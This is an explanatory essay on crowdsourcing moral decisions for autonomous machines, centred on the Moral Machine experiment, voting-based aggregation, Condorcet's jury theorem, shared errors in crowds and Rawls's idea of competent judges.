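# Crowdsourcing Moral Choices for Machines: How It Works, What It Assumes and Where New Dilemmas Defeat It

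## What it means to crowdsource a machine's moral choices

A driverless car's brakes fail as it approaches a pedestrian crossing. Two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If the car stays on course, it will kill all three. If it swerves, the crash will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) use this case in *The Moral Machine experiment* to illustrate the Moral Machine, their website where members of the public choose between such outcomes.

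Crowdsourcing is one way to decide in advance what the car should do. Researchers ask many people what should happen in situations like this one, combine the answers, and build the result into the machine, which then acts on it when no human is there to decide. Supporters believe the combined answer is more objective than any one person's opinion, including the programmer's.

### Machines and moral dilemmas

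Crowdsourcing a machine's moral choices belongs to machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. Computer ethics, an older field, deals with what people do with their computers. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) introduced machine ethics through driverless trains, which were already common at airports, and a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. The example raises the question of whether a train's software should take account of who is on the track, which the trains of 2006 did not do.

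Allen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether a computer could ever have a mind, but they thought engineers could proceed anyway, because the practical task is to make an autonomous machine behave acceptably. A machine that doesn't know it is doing harm can still hurt people, though it may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire. Crowdsourcing is likewise a proposal about how machines should behave, so its defenders don't have to believe that a self-driving car understands anything.

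Philosophers use the term "moral dilemma" rather strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of a borrowed weapon, whose owner asks for it back after losing his mind, fails that test because preventing harm plainly matters more than returning property on time. A stronger candidate appears in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live and will have both killed if she refuses. Kant and Mill assumed that a sound moral theory would allow no genuine dilemmas, and philosophers still argue about whether any exist.

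For machines, the broader sense of "moral dilemma" is the useful one, meaning any choice where every available option harms someone or breaks a moral requirement. An engineer doesn't have to wait until it's settled whether one requirement overrides the other, because a car with no brakes will hit somebody either way.

Some writers have argued that a machine should not act on its own where there is no consensus about what is right. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reply in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, that deciding not to act is also a moral decision. In the opening case, for example, the three pedestrians die if the machine does nothing.

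It is very hard to estimate how often real cars face such a choice. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die in crashes cannot report a dilemma, and that survivors may never have noticed one. They think people need to agree on an answer beforehand, however rare the cases turn out to be. They add that cars will more commonly face a risk of harm than certain harm, and will have to divide that risk among the people on the road.

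### Principles from the top down, judgments from the bottom up

A designer who works from the top down writes a moral theory into software, which then ranks the options by it. This makes the machine's behaviour predictable. One of the simplest principles is to kill as few people as possible, but in the opening case it produces a tie, with three deaths either way. The designer can add a second rule to break the tie. For example, giving priority to people who obey the signal would kill the pedestrians, while protecting pedestrians before passengers would kill the family. Allen and colleagues complained more generally that the principles philosophers propose often lead to incompatible recommendations or none. They expected hand-written constraints to yield a "bounded morality", good enough as long as the designers had predicted the situation.

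In a bottom-up approach, the designer collects people's judgments about a set of cases and has a program learn the pattern. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) explain how this could work. The designer describes each option by its features, which are properties a computer can record as numbers. For a car, these might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault; for a donated kidney, the chance that the patient's body rejects it and how urgently the patient needs it. The program learns to predict people's judgments from these features, so nobody has to state a principle.

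According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the main risk is that the program learns the wrong rule, or cannot reliably extend what it has learned to cases unlike those in its training data. Many designers mix the two approaches, for example by fixing a few rules by hand and learning the rest. Somebody still has to choose which features the program considers, and Conitzer and colleagues admit that this is hard even in a narrow field. It is unclear, for example, whether a large donation to medical research should count in a patient's favour. If the designer leaves that feature off the list, it cannot count, however many people would have wanted it to. Learning from human judgments therefore reduces the designer's influence over the outcome but does not remove it.

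### Why ask a crowd

Top-down programming needs a moral theory to program, and ethicists have not agreed on one. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much two famous theories can differ. It applies a rule based on each theory to 200 imagined crashes in which a car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The utilitarian rule was to take whichever action hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian rule was to always stay on course, on the ground that nobody may use a person as a means to an end. The utilitarian rule made the car swerve in 140 of the crashes, so the two rules gave different instructions in 70% of them. Both rules are crude, and many Kantians would reject the second, but moral philosophers have been refining the theories themselves for a very long time without reaching agreement.

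Handing the matter to a committee doesn't guarantee an answer either. A German commission of experts in ethics, technology and law drew up the first official guidelines for driverless cars. It recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting one victim against another. The first rule seems to favour hitting one person to spare five, which the second seems to forbid. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist article by the Moral Machine's creators, remarks that it is hard to know what to do with a document that recommends both.

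Meanwhile, somebody has to finish the software, and a programmer who picks the tie-breaking rule alone puts a private opinion into every car that runs it, perhaps without noticing. Allen and colleagues observed that until recently designers had given little thought to the values they were building into their products. Awad and colleagues argue against leaving the decision to engineers or ethicists alone, because even if the ethicists agreed, citizens who disliked their solution could refuse to have the cars on their roads.

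Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, ask how society can agree on ethical truth, or an approximation to it, when even ethicists cannot. They answer that a machine does not need this agreement, because it can follow a combination of people's opinions about particular dilemmas, which people can give without sharing a moral theory. Conitzer and colleagues go further and hope that the combination may be morally better than any single contributor, because individual mistakes cancel out. However, a method could produce choices that the public accepts but that are morally wrong.

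### The procedure in outline

Noothigattu and colleagues divide the work into four steps. First, the researchers collect moral choices by having each respondent compare a few dozen pairs of options. Second, a program models each respondent by finding the weights that best reproduce that person's choices. A weight is how much a feature counts for or against an option, and the program can use the weights to estimate what the respondent would choose between options he or she never saw. Third, the researchers combine the individual models into a summary model, a single set of weights that stands in for all the respondents. Fourth, when the car faces a dilemma, its software describes the options by their features, uses the summary model to work out how the respondents would rank them, and applies a voting rule, a procedure that turns many rankings into a winner. The researchers reserve this step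 for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do. Merging many people's choices, or models of their choices, into one verdict is called aggregation.

The car therefore acts on a prediction of how people would have voted on the crash, not on an actual vote, and how far to trust that prediction depends on what the researchers asked. A dilemma is known if the researchers varied all of its morally relevant features in their questions. The opening case is known to anyone using the Moral Machine's data, because the site varied nine factors, including the age and number of the people at risk, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. It would be known even if no visitor had judged that exact combination of people. The site could generate more than 26 million different dilemmas, and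 researchers fit weights to predict how people would judge the ones nobody saw.

A new dilemma has a feature, an option or a range of values that the questions did not cover. Suppose that staying on course gives the three pedestrians an even chance of jumping clear, while swerving is certain to kill a single passenger. The Moral Machine's creators acknowledge that their scenarios left out uncertainty about outcomes, so the answers don't show how people would weigh one certain death against an even chance of death for three people. An engineer could multiply deaths by their probability, which gives one and a half expected deaths for staying on course and one for swerving, so the car would swerve and kill the passenger. This calculation adds a moral view about risk that no respondent had a chance to endorse, yet the car would act on the result exactly as it acts on a verdict about a known dilemma.

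The method also depends on respondents answering in good faith, choosing what they sincerely judge right rather than answering to amuse themselves, gain an advantage or do harm. A click on a website looks the same whatever the motive, so insincere answers count toward the combined verdict unless someone finds a way to detect them.

### Where the idea is in use

Driverless cars are the best-known application, mostly through surveys. The Moral Machine's creators do not want its visitors' preferences translated directly into policy or coded into vehicles. They see the answers as one more source for policymakers, alongside opinion polls and public comment periods. Yet Awad, Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the site, also co-wrote the voting-based proposal, which uses the site's data to automate the decision. The answers have to meet a much higher standard to steer a car than to advise a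 regulator.

Researchers are still finding uses for that data. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the crowd's answers as a benchmark. The study gave a range of language models 10,000 scenarios built on the site's nine factors, computed how strongly each factor influenced each model's choices, and measured the distance between those nine numbers and the human ones. A small distance shows that a model agrees with the site's visitors, which is evidence of good moral judgment only if the visitors have it. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask instead which options a society should consent to at all, leaving the final choice among those for later. They tested their methods on data from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decision-making.

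Scarce medical goods raise the same kind of problem. People disagree about whether a ventilator should go to whoever came first, to the patient with the best chance of recovery, or to a surgeon who will go on to save others. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the matches. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an experiment by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 online workers to choose between eight simplified types of patient and derived a weight for each type. The algorithm used the weights only to break ties between plans that matched the same, maximum number of patients, which limits the damage a bad weight can do.

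The largest use by far is in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. Mbrice and colleagues call this a dominant method for the later stages of training. It resembles the procedure above, except that developers usually fit a single model to everybody's ratings instead of modelling each rater separately. Some developers have also held public consultations on the rules their models should follow.

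Mbrice and colleagues applied the same training method to their 200 crashes. The resulting driving agent agreed with the utilitarian rule in only 42.5 percent of the test scenarios. In about half of all scenarios, it sacrificed itself, a choice the human raters had rewarded, instead of taking the action with the fewest casualties. The researchers conclude that such training picks up ethics "as humans live it". However, they used only two human raters, both from a college population, and concede that the finding may not hold for anyone else.

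## Deciding what the crowd's verdict is supposed to show

Two raters from one college are too few to represent anyone else, but even a very large survey can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose two million people, drawn from every country, compared the same crashes, and 60% of them wanted the car to swerve. The result could be evidence that swerving is right, a fair way to settle a disagreement that argument won't resolve, or a forecast of which cars the public will accept. A result that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another, so researchers need to decide what they want the verdict to show before they start asking questions.

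### Three meanings of "objective"

In one sense, the combined verdict is almost by definition more objective than one person's opinion, because it is free of one person's quirks. A programmer who dislikes dogs can write that dislike into a car, but has hardly any influence as one respondent among 10,000. A fair compromise needs this kind of objectivity, since its purpose is to stop anyone from imposing a view on everybody else.

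People also call a finding objective when different observers agree on it. Agreement comes in degrees, but a simple majority vote treats a verdict with 95% support the same as one with 51%, which reflects very little agreement. A manufacturer or regulator who wants to know what the public will accept should care about the difference.

The most ambitious sense is truth that does not depend on what anyone thinks. The Earth went round the Sun even when almost everybody believed the opposite. If some moral claims are true in this way, a crowd can be unanimous and wrong, and its verdict is at best evidence, like a witness's statement about a crime. If a whole town approves of slavery, its verdict is wrong even though everyone there accepts it and it does not depend on any individual's quirks.

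Agreement with the crowd is easy to confuse with being right. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. Delphi rated "killing a bear" as wrong and "killing a bear to save a child" as okay. On examples it had not seen, it matched the crowd's judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time. Delphi's score would be just as high if the crowd were mistaken and Delphi had learned the mistake.

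Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, one that reports what people judge. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that the model is normative, meaning that it lays down what is right, because its design assumes that a set of judgments about snippets of text can approximate a valid system of ethics. Whoever is right about Delphi, the objection is hard to avoid for a car, because a car that swerves is acting on a judgment, not just reporting one.

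### Evidence or compromise

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes several ways a designer could respond when people disagree. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, one of them is right, so a machine advising them should treat their beliefs as evidence. Robinson calls this an epistemic solution. If Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, and the machine should look for a plan that is fair to both, which is a compromise solution.

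It is not obvious which of these cases moral disagreement resembles. A designer could also ignore the disagreement and apply a moral theory, but people usually disagree about which theory to apply. Robinson counts the voting-based proposal of Noothigattu and colleagues and the weights that online workers supplied for kidney exchanges as compromises. Conitzer and colleagues leave room for both interpretations. They write that a moral AI system doesn't have to dictate one true answer and could let models of different people's values vote, or use only the values that everyone shares. But they also hope that the combination will be morally better than any single contributor, which makes sense only if some answers are better than others.

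The choice can change what the car does. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents think that swerving is slightly better than staying on course, while the other 40 think it is a grave wrong. A majority vote makes the car swerve. Under an epistemic solution, we might instead treat the split as a 60% chance that swerving is slightly better and a 40% chance that it is gravely wrong. According to Robinson, the most popular rule for acting under this kind of uncertainty is to maximise expected moral value. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "grave wrong" as minus 5, swerving scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. Staying on course scores zero, so the car stays on course. This calculation requires data on how serious each respondent thinks the wrong would be, but a click on one of two pictures records only which outcome the respondent chose.

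The two solutions also treat mistaken people differently. If the machine already has information that the cinema is closed, it need not give weight to Alice's belief that it is open. Similarly, a researcher who wants evidence should discount answers that come from a known prejudice. In a compromise, however, people have a say because the decision affects them, and being wrong doesn't obviously take away their say.

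Compromise is the more popular approach among AI researchers, and Robinson suspects this is partly because many people outside moral philosophy doubt that there are any moral facts. Designers who choose compromise don't have to show that the crowd is right, but no method of compromise guarantees that everyone will accept the outcome, and an epistemic solution that gives everyone an equal say might do just as well. People may also object to a machine that only predicts how a vote would have gone, because its decisions don't rest on the right reasons. This objection applies to the voting-based car, since nobody votes on the actual crash. Robinson thinks designers should choose between the approaches by considering the moral risks of each.

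### How individual mistakes cancel

Conitzer and colleagues make their argument in reply to the worry that a machine trained on human judgments can never be morally better than humans. They expect "idiosyncratic" mistakes, those peculiar to one person, to cancel out when many people's views are combined. One respondent misreads the picture, another is too hard on jaywalkers after a near miss that morning, and a third is too easy on them. These errors point in different directions, so none should affect the total much. The program's verdicts may even differ from some of the judgments it was trained on.

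The mathematics behind this hope dates from 1785, when the French philosopher Condorcet considered a jury choosing between two options, exactly one of which is correct. His theorem, in its classical form, has three conditions. The jurors must be equally competent, each more likely than not to pick the correct option. Their errors must be independent, so that once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one juror got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. The jurors must also vote sincerely. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, point out that the sincerity condition went unnoticed until the 1990s, because people assumed that jurors who all wanted the correct verdict would have no reason to vote against their own judgment. Such jurors sometimes do have a reason, and a website's visitors may not want the correct verdict.

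If three respondents are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one of them. Larger crowds do much better, even when each person is right only 55% of the time. The majority in a crowd of 100 is then right about 85% of the time, and in a crowd of 600 more than 99% of the time.

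This works because, as the crowd grows, the share of correct votes settles close to the competence of its members. Asking more people therefore helps only if their competence is above 50%. In a large crowd, the correct option wins if competence is 55%, but the wrong option wins if it is 45%, and wins more reliably the more people vote. A crowd of 100 with a competence of 45% is right only about 15% of the time, and a crowd of 600 less than 1% of the time.

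The theorem can be extended to more than two options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each person then has to be more likely to pick the correct option than any other single option, but the probability of picking it may be well below one half.

Dietrich and Spiekermann think the theorem proves too much. If each voter were right 51% of the time, the probability that a majority of 100,000 would be right is about 0.99999999987. Modern democracies have far more voters than that, so they would hardly ever make a mistake in a two-way choice. Nobody believes this, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must usually be false.

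### When the crowd shares an error

Dietrich and Spiekermann mainly blame the assumption that respondents are independent. Respondents can fail to be independent even if they never talk to each other or see each other's answers. Suppose a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. If the banks' published accounts make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake, because they have all read the same accounts. They may also share a faulty theory. Adding more economists who rely on the same accounts and theory doesn't help much.

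Visitors to the Moral Machine are in a similar position. They see the same simplified drawings, with the same facts left out, and many of them grew up with the same ideas about whose life matters. Statisticians call these shared influences common causes. They make errors cluster, so if one person makes a mistake, others have probably made it too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Each respondent has a 60% chance of being right on 80% of the questions, but a common prejudice lowers that chance to 40% on the other 20%. Within each kind of question, their remaining errors are independent. A single respondent is therefore right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If all the errors were independent, a majority of 101 respondents would be right about 89% of the time, and a huge crowd practically always. With the shared prejudice, the majority of 101 is right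 about 79% of the time, and no crowd of any size gets above 80%, because a large crowd is nearly always wrong on the questions the prejudice affects.

The average does not show who is harmed by this. On a prejudiced question, one respondent picked at random has a 40% chance of being right, while the majority of 101 has a chance of about 2%. People targeted by the prejudice would be much better off if the car followed a random member of the public rather than the majority.

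The illustration satisfies the conditions of the more modest theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann propose in place of Condorcet's. They require errors to be independent only given the common causes. They also let competence fall below one half on some questions, provided that it exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. Here it is 0.1 above one half on 80% of questions and 0.1 below on 20%. Under these conditions, larger crowds are more reliable than smaller ones but still fallible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, their reliability levels off at the probability that the shared influences favour the correct answer, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If the prejudice affected 60% of questions instead of 20%, the condition on competence would fail and a bigger crowd would do worse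 overall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes why assuming that people are competent on every kind of question rarely rescues Condorcet's near-certainty. To make errors independent, the theorist has to hold fixed everything that respondents have in common, including misleading evidence and bad habits of thought. But with those fixed, the evidence or the habits will lead most people astray on some questions. Making independence more plausible therefore makes it less plausible that people are competent on every kind of question.

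It is hard to tell whether one of the Moral Machine's results reflects insight or shared error. Its creators report in Behavioral Scientist that the public largely approved of sparing children over the elderly, while the German expert commission rejected any discrimination by age. The public may be right that a child has more to lose, or it may share a prejudice against old people. The site's forty million decisions show very precisely what its visitors prefer, but another forty million from similar people would not settle which explanation is correct.

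### Whether people are better than a coin

The most confident defence of the public's competence comes from Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, in their book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018). They stress how little the theorem asks. People with no information at all would answer at random and be right half the time, so anyone who knows even a little should do slightly better. Goodin and Spiekermann also define the correct choice as the best of the options on offer. A respondent looking at two crashes therefore doesn't have to work out the ideal response, only the less bad of the two. (If the designer left out the best response, even a perfect crowd cannot choose it.)

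Ignorant people guess, but prejudiced people are systematically wrong and can easily do worse than guessing. Goodin and Spiekermann hope that the variety of people who vote in a democracy will reduce the influence of such biases. That may work when different groups are biased in different directions, but it can't correct a bias that everybody has. Moral Machine visitors mostly spared people over animals, and if this is a bias towards their own species, no amount of diversity among human respondents would reveal it.

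When a crowd forecasts rainfall, we can check its accuracy against a rain gauge. We have no independent measure of whether answers to moral questions are correct, and if we did, the car could use it instead of the crowd's verdict. Robinson doubts, for a related reason, that a vote would reveal moral truth. If moral truth is anything like physics, a vote would give us "folk morality", which may be about as accurate as the folk physics of people who have never studied the subject. The comparison is not decisive, because most people get far more practice at moral judgment than at physics, though hardly any of that practice involves deciding whom a car should hit.

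Even without an answer key, we can check whether the crowd's answers are consistent with one another. In *Collective Wisdom*, List argues that a wise group needs coherent judgments as well as accurate ones, and that majority voting can turn coherent individuals into an incoherent group. Here is a version of his example with a car. Ana thinks that the pedestrians are at fault and that people at fault should bear the danger, so she concludes that the pedestrians should bear it. Ben agrees that they are at fault but thinks fault is irrelevant, so he rejects her conclusion. Cleo agrees with Ana that people at fault should bear the danger but thinks these pedestrians are blameless, so she rejects the conclusion too. Two of the three therefore accept each of Ana's premises, but two of the three also reject the conclusion that follows from them.

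The pedestrians are safe if researchers ask only about the conclusion, but in danger if researchers ask about the reasons and let the car draw the conclusion. List reports a theorem showing that changing the voting method is not enough to avoid this problem. Suppose a method accepts any coherent set of individual opinions, always gives an answer, and treats every claim in the same way. When the claims are logically connected in the relevant way, the method can always give coherent results only if it follows one person on everything or does the opposite of what that person says. A designer therefore has to give something up, for example by accepting a claim only when a large majority supports it and leaving other questions undecided, which is not much help when the car has to act.

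### What would make the answer correct

The jury theorem requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. Otherwise "the majority is probably right" has no meaning. This creates a dilemma for anyone who applies the theorem to moral questions, because which of its conditions fails depends on the account of what makes moral answers correct.

Suppose first that moral realism is true, so that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes or change from country to country. Then large crowds of competent, independent voters should nearly all reach the same answer. But real democracies reach opposite decisions about euthanasia and same-sex marriage, and the same country often reverses its decision after an election. If each question has one correct answer, many majorities have been wrong, so we cannot assume that voters in general are competent and independent enough for their majorities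 to be reliable.

The Moral Machine's results are less divided than this, but they have the same problem. Awad and colleagues found that most countries agreed on the direction of the main preferences but differed a good deal in their strength, which matters when a machine has to weigh one feature against another. The site's creators add in Behavioral Scientist that people in countries with a strong rule of law are more willing to protect pedestrians who obey the signal over those who don't, while obeying the signal makes little difference to people's choices elsewhere. A car that followed local preferences might therefore hit different people in two countries, even though each country's data came from a large crowd.

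A realist can reply that moral facts depend on circumstances, which is quite plausible for jaywalking. In a city where everyone ignores the signals, crossing on red is little evidence of recklessness, so perhaps both crowds are right about their own roads. The reply is less plausible for age or social status, since it is hard to see what local fact would make an old person's life matter less in one country than in another. The argument from disagreement also shows only that some crowds are wrong. A particular crowd could still be very reliable, though we don't know which one.

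The alternative is that a society's own values make an answer correct. Goodin and Spiekermann are inclined to think the theorem would work on this basis too. On one version, conventionalism, the correct answer is whatever the community's prevailing norms recommend. People probably know their own community's norms well enough to do better than chance. But when a website asks what the car should do, many visitors will give their own opinion, including those who think the local norms are terrible. Their answers are sincere, but they answer a different question from the one the theorem requires. Researchers could fix this by asking, "What do most people around here think is right?" They would then be collecting reports of local morality, and dissenters would have no way to object.

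On the other version, majoritarianism, the correct answer is whatever is right from the majority's point of view. A direct survey can then meet the conditions fairly easily, because each person needs only to recognise what follows from their own values. But the conclusion is also weaker, since a large majority vote is very likely to identify only what the majority favours, as a good opinion poll would. This is useful for measuring acceptance, but it gives someone in the minority no reason to think that the majority is right.

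The dilemma leaves room for positions in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorems don't depend on moral realism. If people construct moral facts together, those facts can serve as the standard, provided that people construct them before the vote and not through it. But anyone who appeals to such a standard has to say what it is and then ask respondents about it.

### Rawls and the competent judge

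If the general public may be no more reliable than a coin toss, one could look for better judges. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) proposed to discover moral principles by studying the "considered judgments" of "competent judges". Jiang and colleagues cite this proposal as the theoretical background for Delphi and describe it as "crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people", although Rawls was much more selective about whose judgments to use.

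Rawls's competent judges need only normal intelligence and an average knowledge of the world. But they must also look for reasons on both sides, be willing to change their minds, know their own prejudices and try to correct for them, and be able to imagine what each competing interest means to the person who has it. Rawls would not let anyone define competence by race or class, or by the answers people give. He wanted to use the agreement of competent judges as support for moral principles, and it would be no support if he had picked the judges because they already accepted those principles. Researchers who are tempted to throw out respondents with shocking opinions risk the same circularity.

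Even a competent judge's opinion counts only under certain conditions. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must feel certain. Everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult. Other competent judges must also have decided similar cases in the same way at other times and places.

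A typical Moral Machine answer fails most of these tests. The crashes are hypothetical, which Rawls explicitly excludes, and deliberately difficult. Respondents don't investigate the case or hear from the pedestrians. The last condition is the most damaging. Rawls says that if a third of the judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the opposite way, and the rest don't know, none of their judgments count. People turn to crowdsourcing because opinion is divided, and when competent judges are divided too, Rawls's method has no data.

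The next stage of his method does look like machine learning. Rawls searches for principles that would reproduce the judges' decisions case by case, much as a program searches for weights that reproduce respondents' choices. He also expects individual "predilections" to cancel out once the principles cover many people and many cases, as Conitzer and colleagues hoped 66 years later. However, reproducing the decisions is only one of his four tests. Competent judges must also be able to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles must help with cases that people still find puzzling. Finally, the principles must be convincing enough that judges will sometimes give up one of their own judgments when they notice that it conflicts with a principle.

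Fitted weights can't pass this last test by themselves. Conitzer and colleagues observe that the weights may contradict some of the answers in the data, but this happens because those answers don't fit the general pattern. Nobody has thought about the conflict and decided that the answers were mistaken. If the general pattern is itself a prejudice, the program's choices may contradict the answers of the few people who didn't share it.

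Rawls also held that the objectivity of moral knowledge depends on whether there is a reasonable and reliable method for testing moral rules and decisions, not on whether moral values exist as separate things in the world. On this view, how people judge matters much more than how many of them do. Twelve people who have heard all sides might produce a more objective verdict than a million who clicked on a picture. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Rawls added top-down constraints of justice in 1971, and that Delphi supplies only the bottom-up part.

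Selecting judges raises a political problem, though. The philosopher David Estlund, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument, grants that some people are more competent than others but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. The people left out could reasonably object to living under the decisions of the people chosen. Their objection is especially strong if the verdict is meant as a compromise, since a compromise is hardly fair to people it affects but excludes.

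### From what people prefer to what is right

A survey can show that most people would have the car spare a child, but that does not by itself show that the car ought to, because a fact about people's preferences does not logically imply anything about what is right. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarises a version of the objection by Hubert Etienne, who argues that the Moral Machine began as a description of what people believe and then inspired systems that would act on those beliefs. Etienne complains that visitors give their first reaction instead of reasoning about what is right, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He says that people facing a serious moral problem debate it instead of voting.

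Part of this is too strong. Condorcet's theorem shows that many weak judgments can add up to a reliable one, even if nobody gives reasons. But the judgments have to contain some information and the errors must not be shared, and Etienne is right that the website does nothing to ensure either. His point about debate is also less decisive than it sounds, because debate doesn't always end in agreement and there is no time for it once a car's brakes have failed.

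The logical gap remains, but it affects all uses of survey data in ethics, and people can close it by adding a moral premise. Someone who treats the verdict as evidence has to assume that people's sincere judgments tend to be right in cases of this kind. Someone who defends it as a compromise can assume instead that everyone affected deserves an equal say, which may be true even if most of them are mistaken. Neither assumption comes from the survey, so designers have to argue for whichever one they use, and people who reject that assumption have no reason to defer to the result.

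The Moral Machine's creators mostly avoid the objection, because they want the answers to inform policymakers, not bind them. In Behavioral Scientist, they deny advocating that "what is popular is always right". Experts who cannot agree might use the public's views to break a tie. They can also reject views they find objectionable, but should expect a reaction and think about how to explain themselves. For example, the German commission could read the survey and still refuse to let cars discriminate by age.

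A regulator can also ask whether a preference reflects experience or prejudice, and can listen to the people it would harm. The voting-based car follows the predicted majority without these checks, so anyone who puts it on the road needs a reason to trust the crowd's answers beyond the number of people who gave them.

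## Choosing the people and the dilemmas

How far to trust a crowd's answers depends partly on who answered, what they saw, and which answers they could give. The Moral Machine is the best case to study because it is by far the largest collection of its kind and has attracted the most detailed criticism.

### A session on the Moral Machine

A visitor sees two drawings of the same accident, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves, and clicks on the preferred outcome. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The software draws the characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a male and a female executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A button opens a written description of who will die, but visitors can also choose from the pictures alone.

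Each session has thirteen of these dilemmas, one of which is completely random. The other twelve test six factors twice each: whether the characters are humans or pets, how many there are, and their age, gender, fitness and social status. In every dilemma the software also varies three other factors: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues launched the site in June 2016. By December 2017 they had collected 39.6 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

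To find out how much each factor mattered, they calculated its average marginal component effect. This is the probability that visitors spare characters with one attribute, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. The effect for age is 0.49. When young characters faced old ones, visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%, a difference of 49 points. The effect would be zero if age made no difference on average, and 1 if visitors always spared the young. The software varied the other factors at random, so the result can't be due, for example, to young characters crossing legally more often.

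*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The strongest are for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). The effects for sparing people who cross legally and people of higher status are both 0.35. The effects are much weaker for fit people over unfit people (0.16), women over men (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course over swerving (0.06). A regulator would not want to copy all of the results. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* points out that visitors put dogs ahead of criminals.

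An average also hides how opinion is distributed. The effect of age would be 0.5 if three-quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or if every visitor spared the young three times out of four. A designer looking for a fair compromise would want to know whether the public is split into two camps or shares the same moderate leaning.

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the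 Southern one, so a single worldwide weight for age would be too high for some countries and too low for others. People in the Southern cluster also had unusually strong preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference than others for sparing humans over pets.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine's visitors selected themselves, since the site went viral and anyone could take part. About 586,000 visitors, roughly a quarter of the total, gave usable personal details, and only 27% of these were women. Most of them had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The site's visitors were also unevenly spread across the world, and a single country supplied 448,125 of them, nearly a fifth.

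Researchers can partly correct for this by counting some answers more than others. If women are 27% of a sample but half of the population, each woman's answers count almost double. Awad and colleagues adjusted the answers of their American visitors in this way to match the country's mix of gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. The main results are therefore unlikely to be due to having asked too many young men. The researchers also found no demographic group that reversed any of the preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly.

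However, this adjustment works only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. Someone who enjoys deciding whom a car should hit may have different views from someone of the same age, gender and income who is disgusted by the question and leaves the site. Giving the first person's answers more weight doesn't make up for the second person's missing ones.

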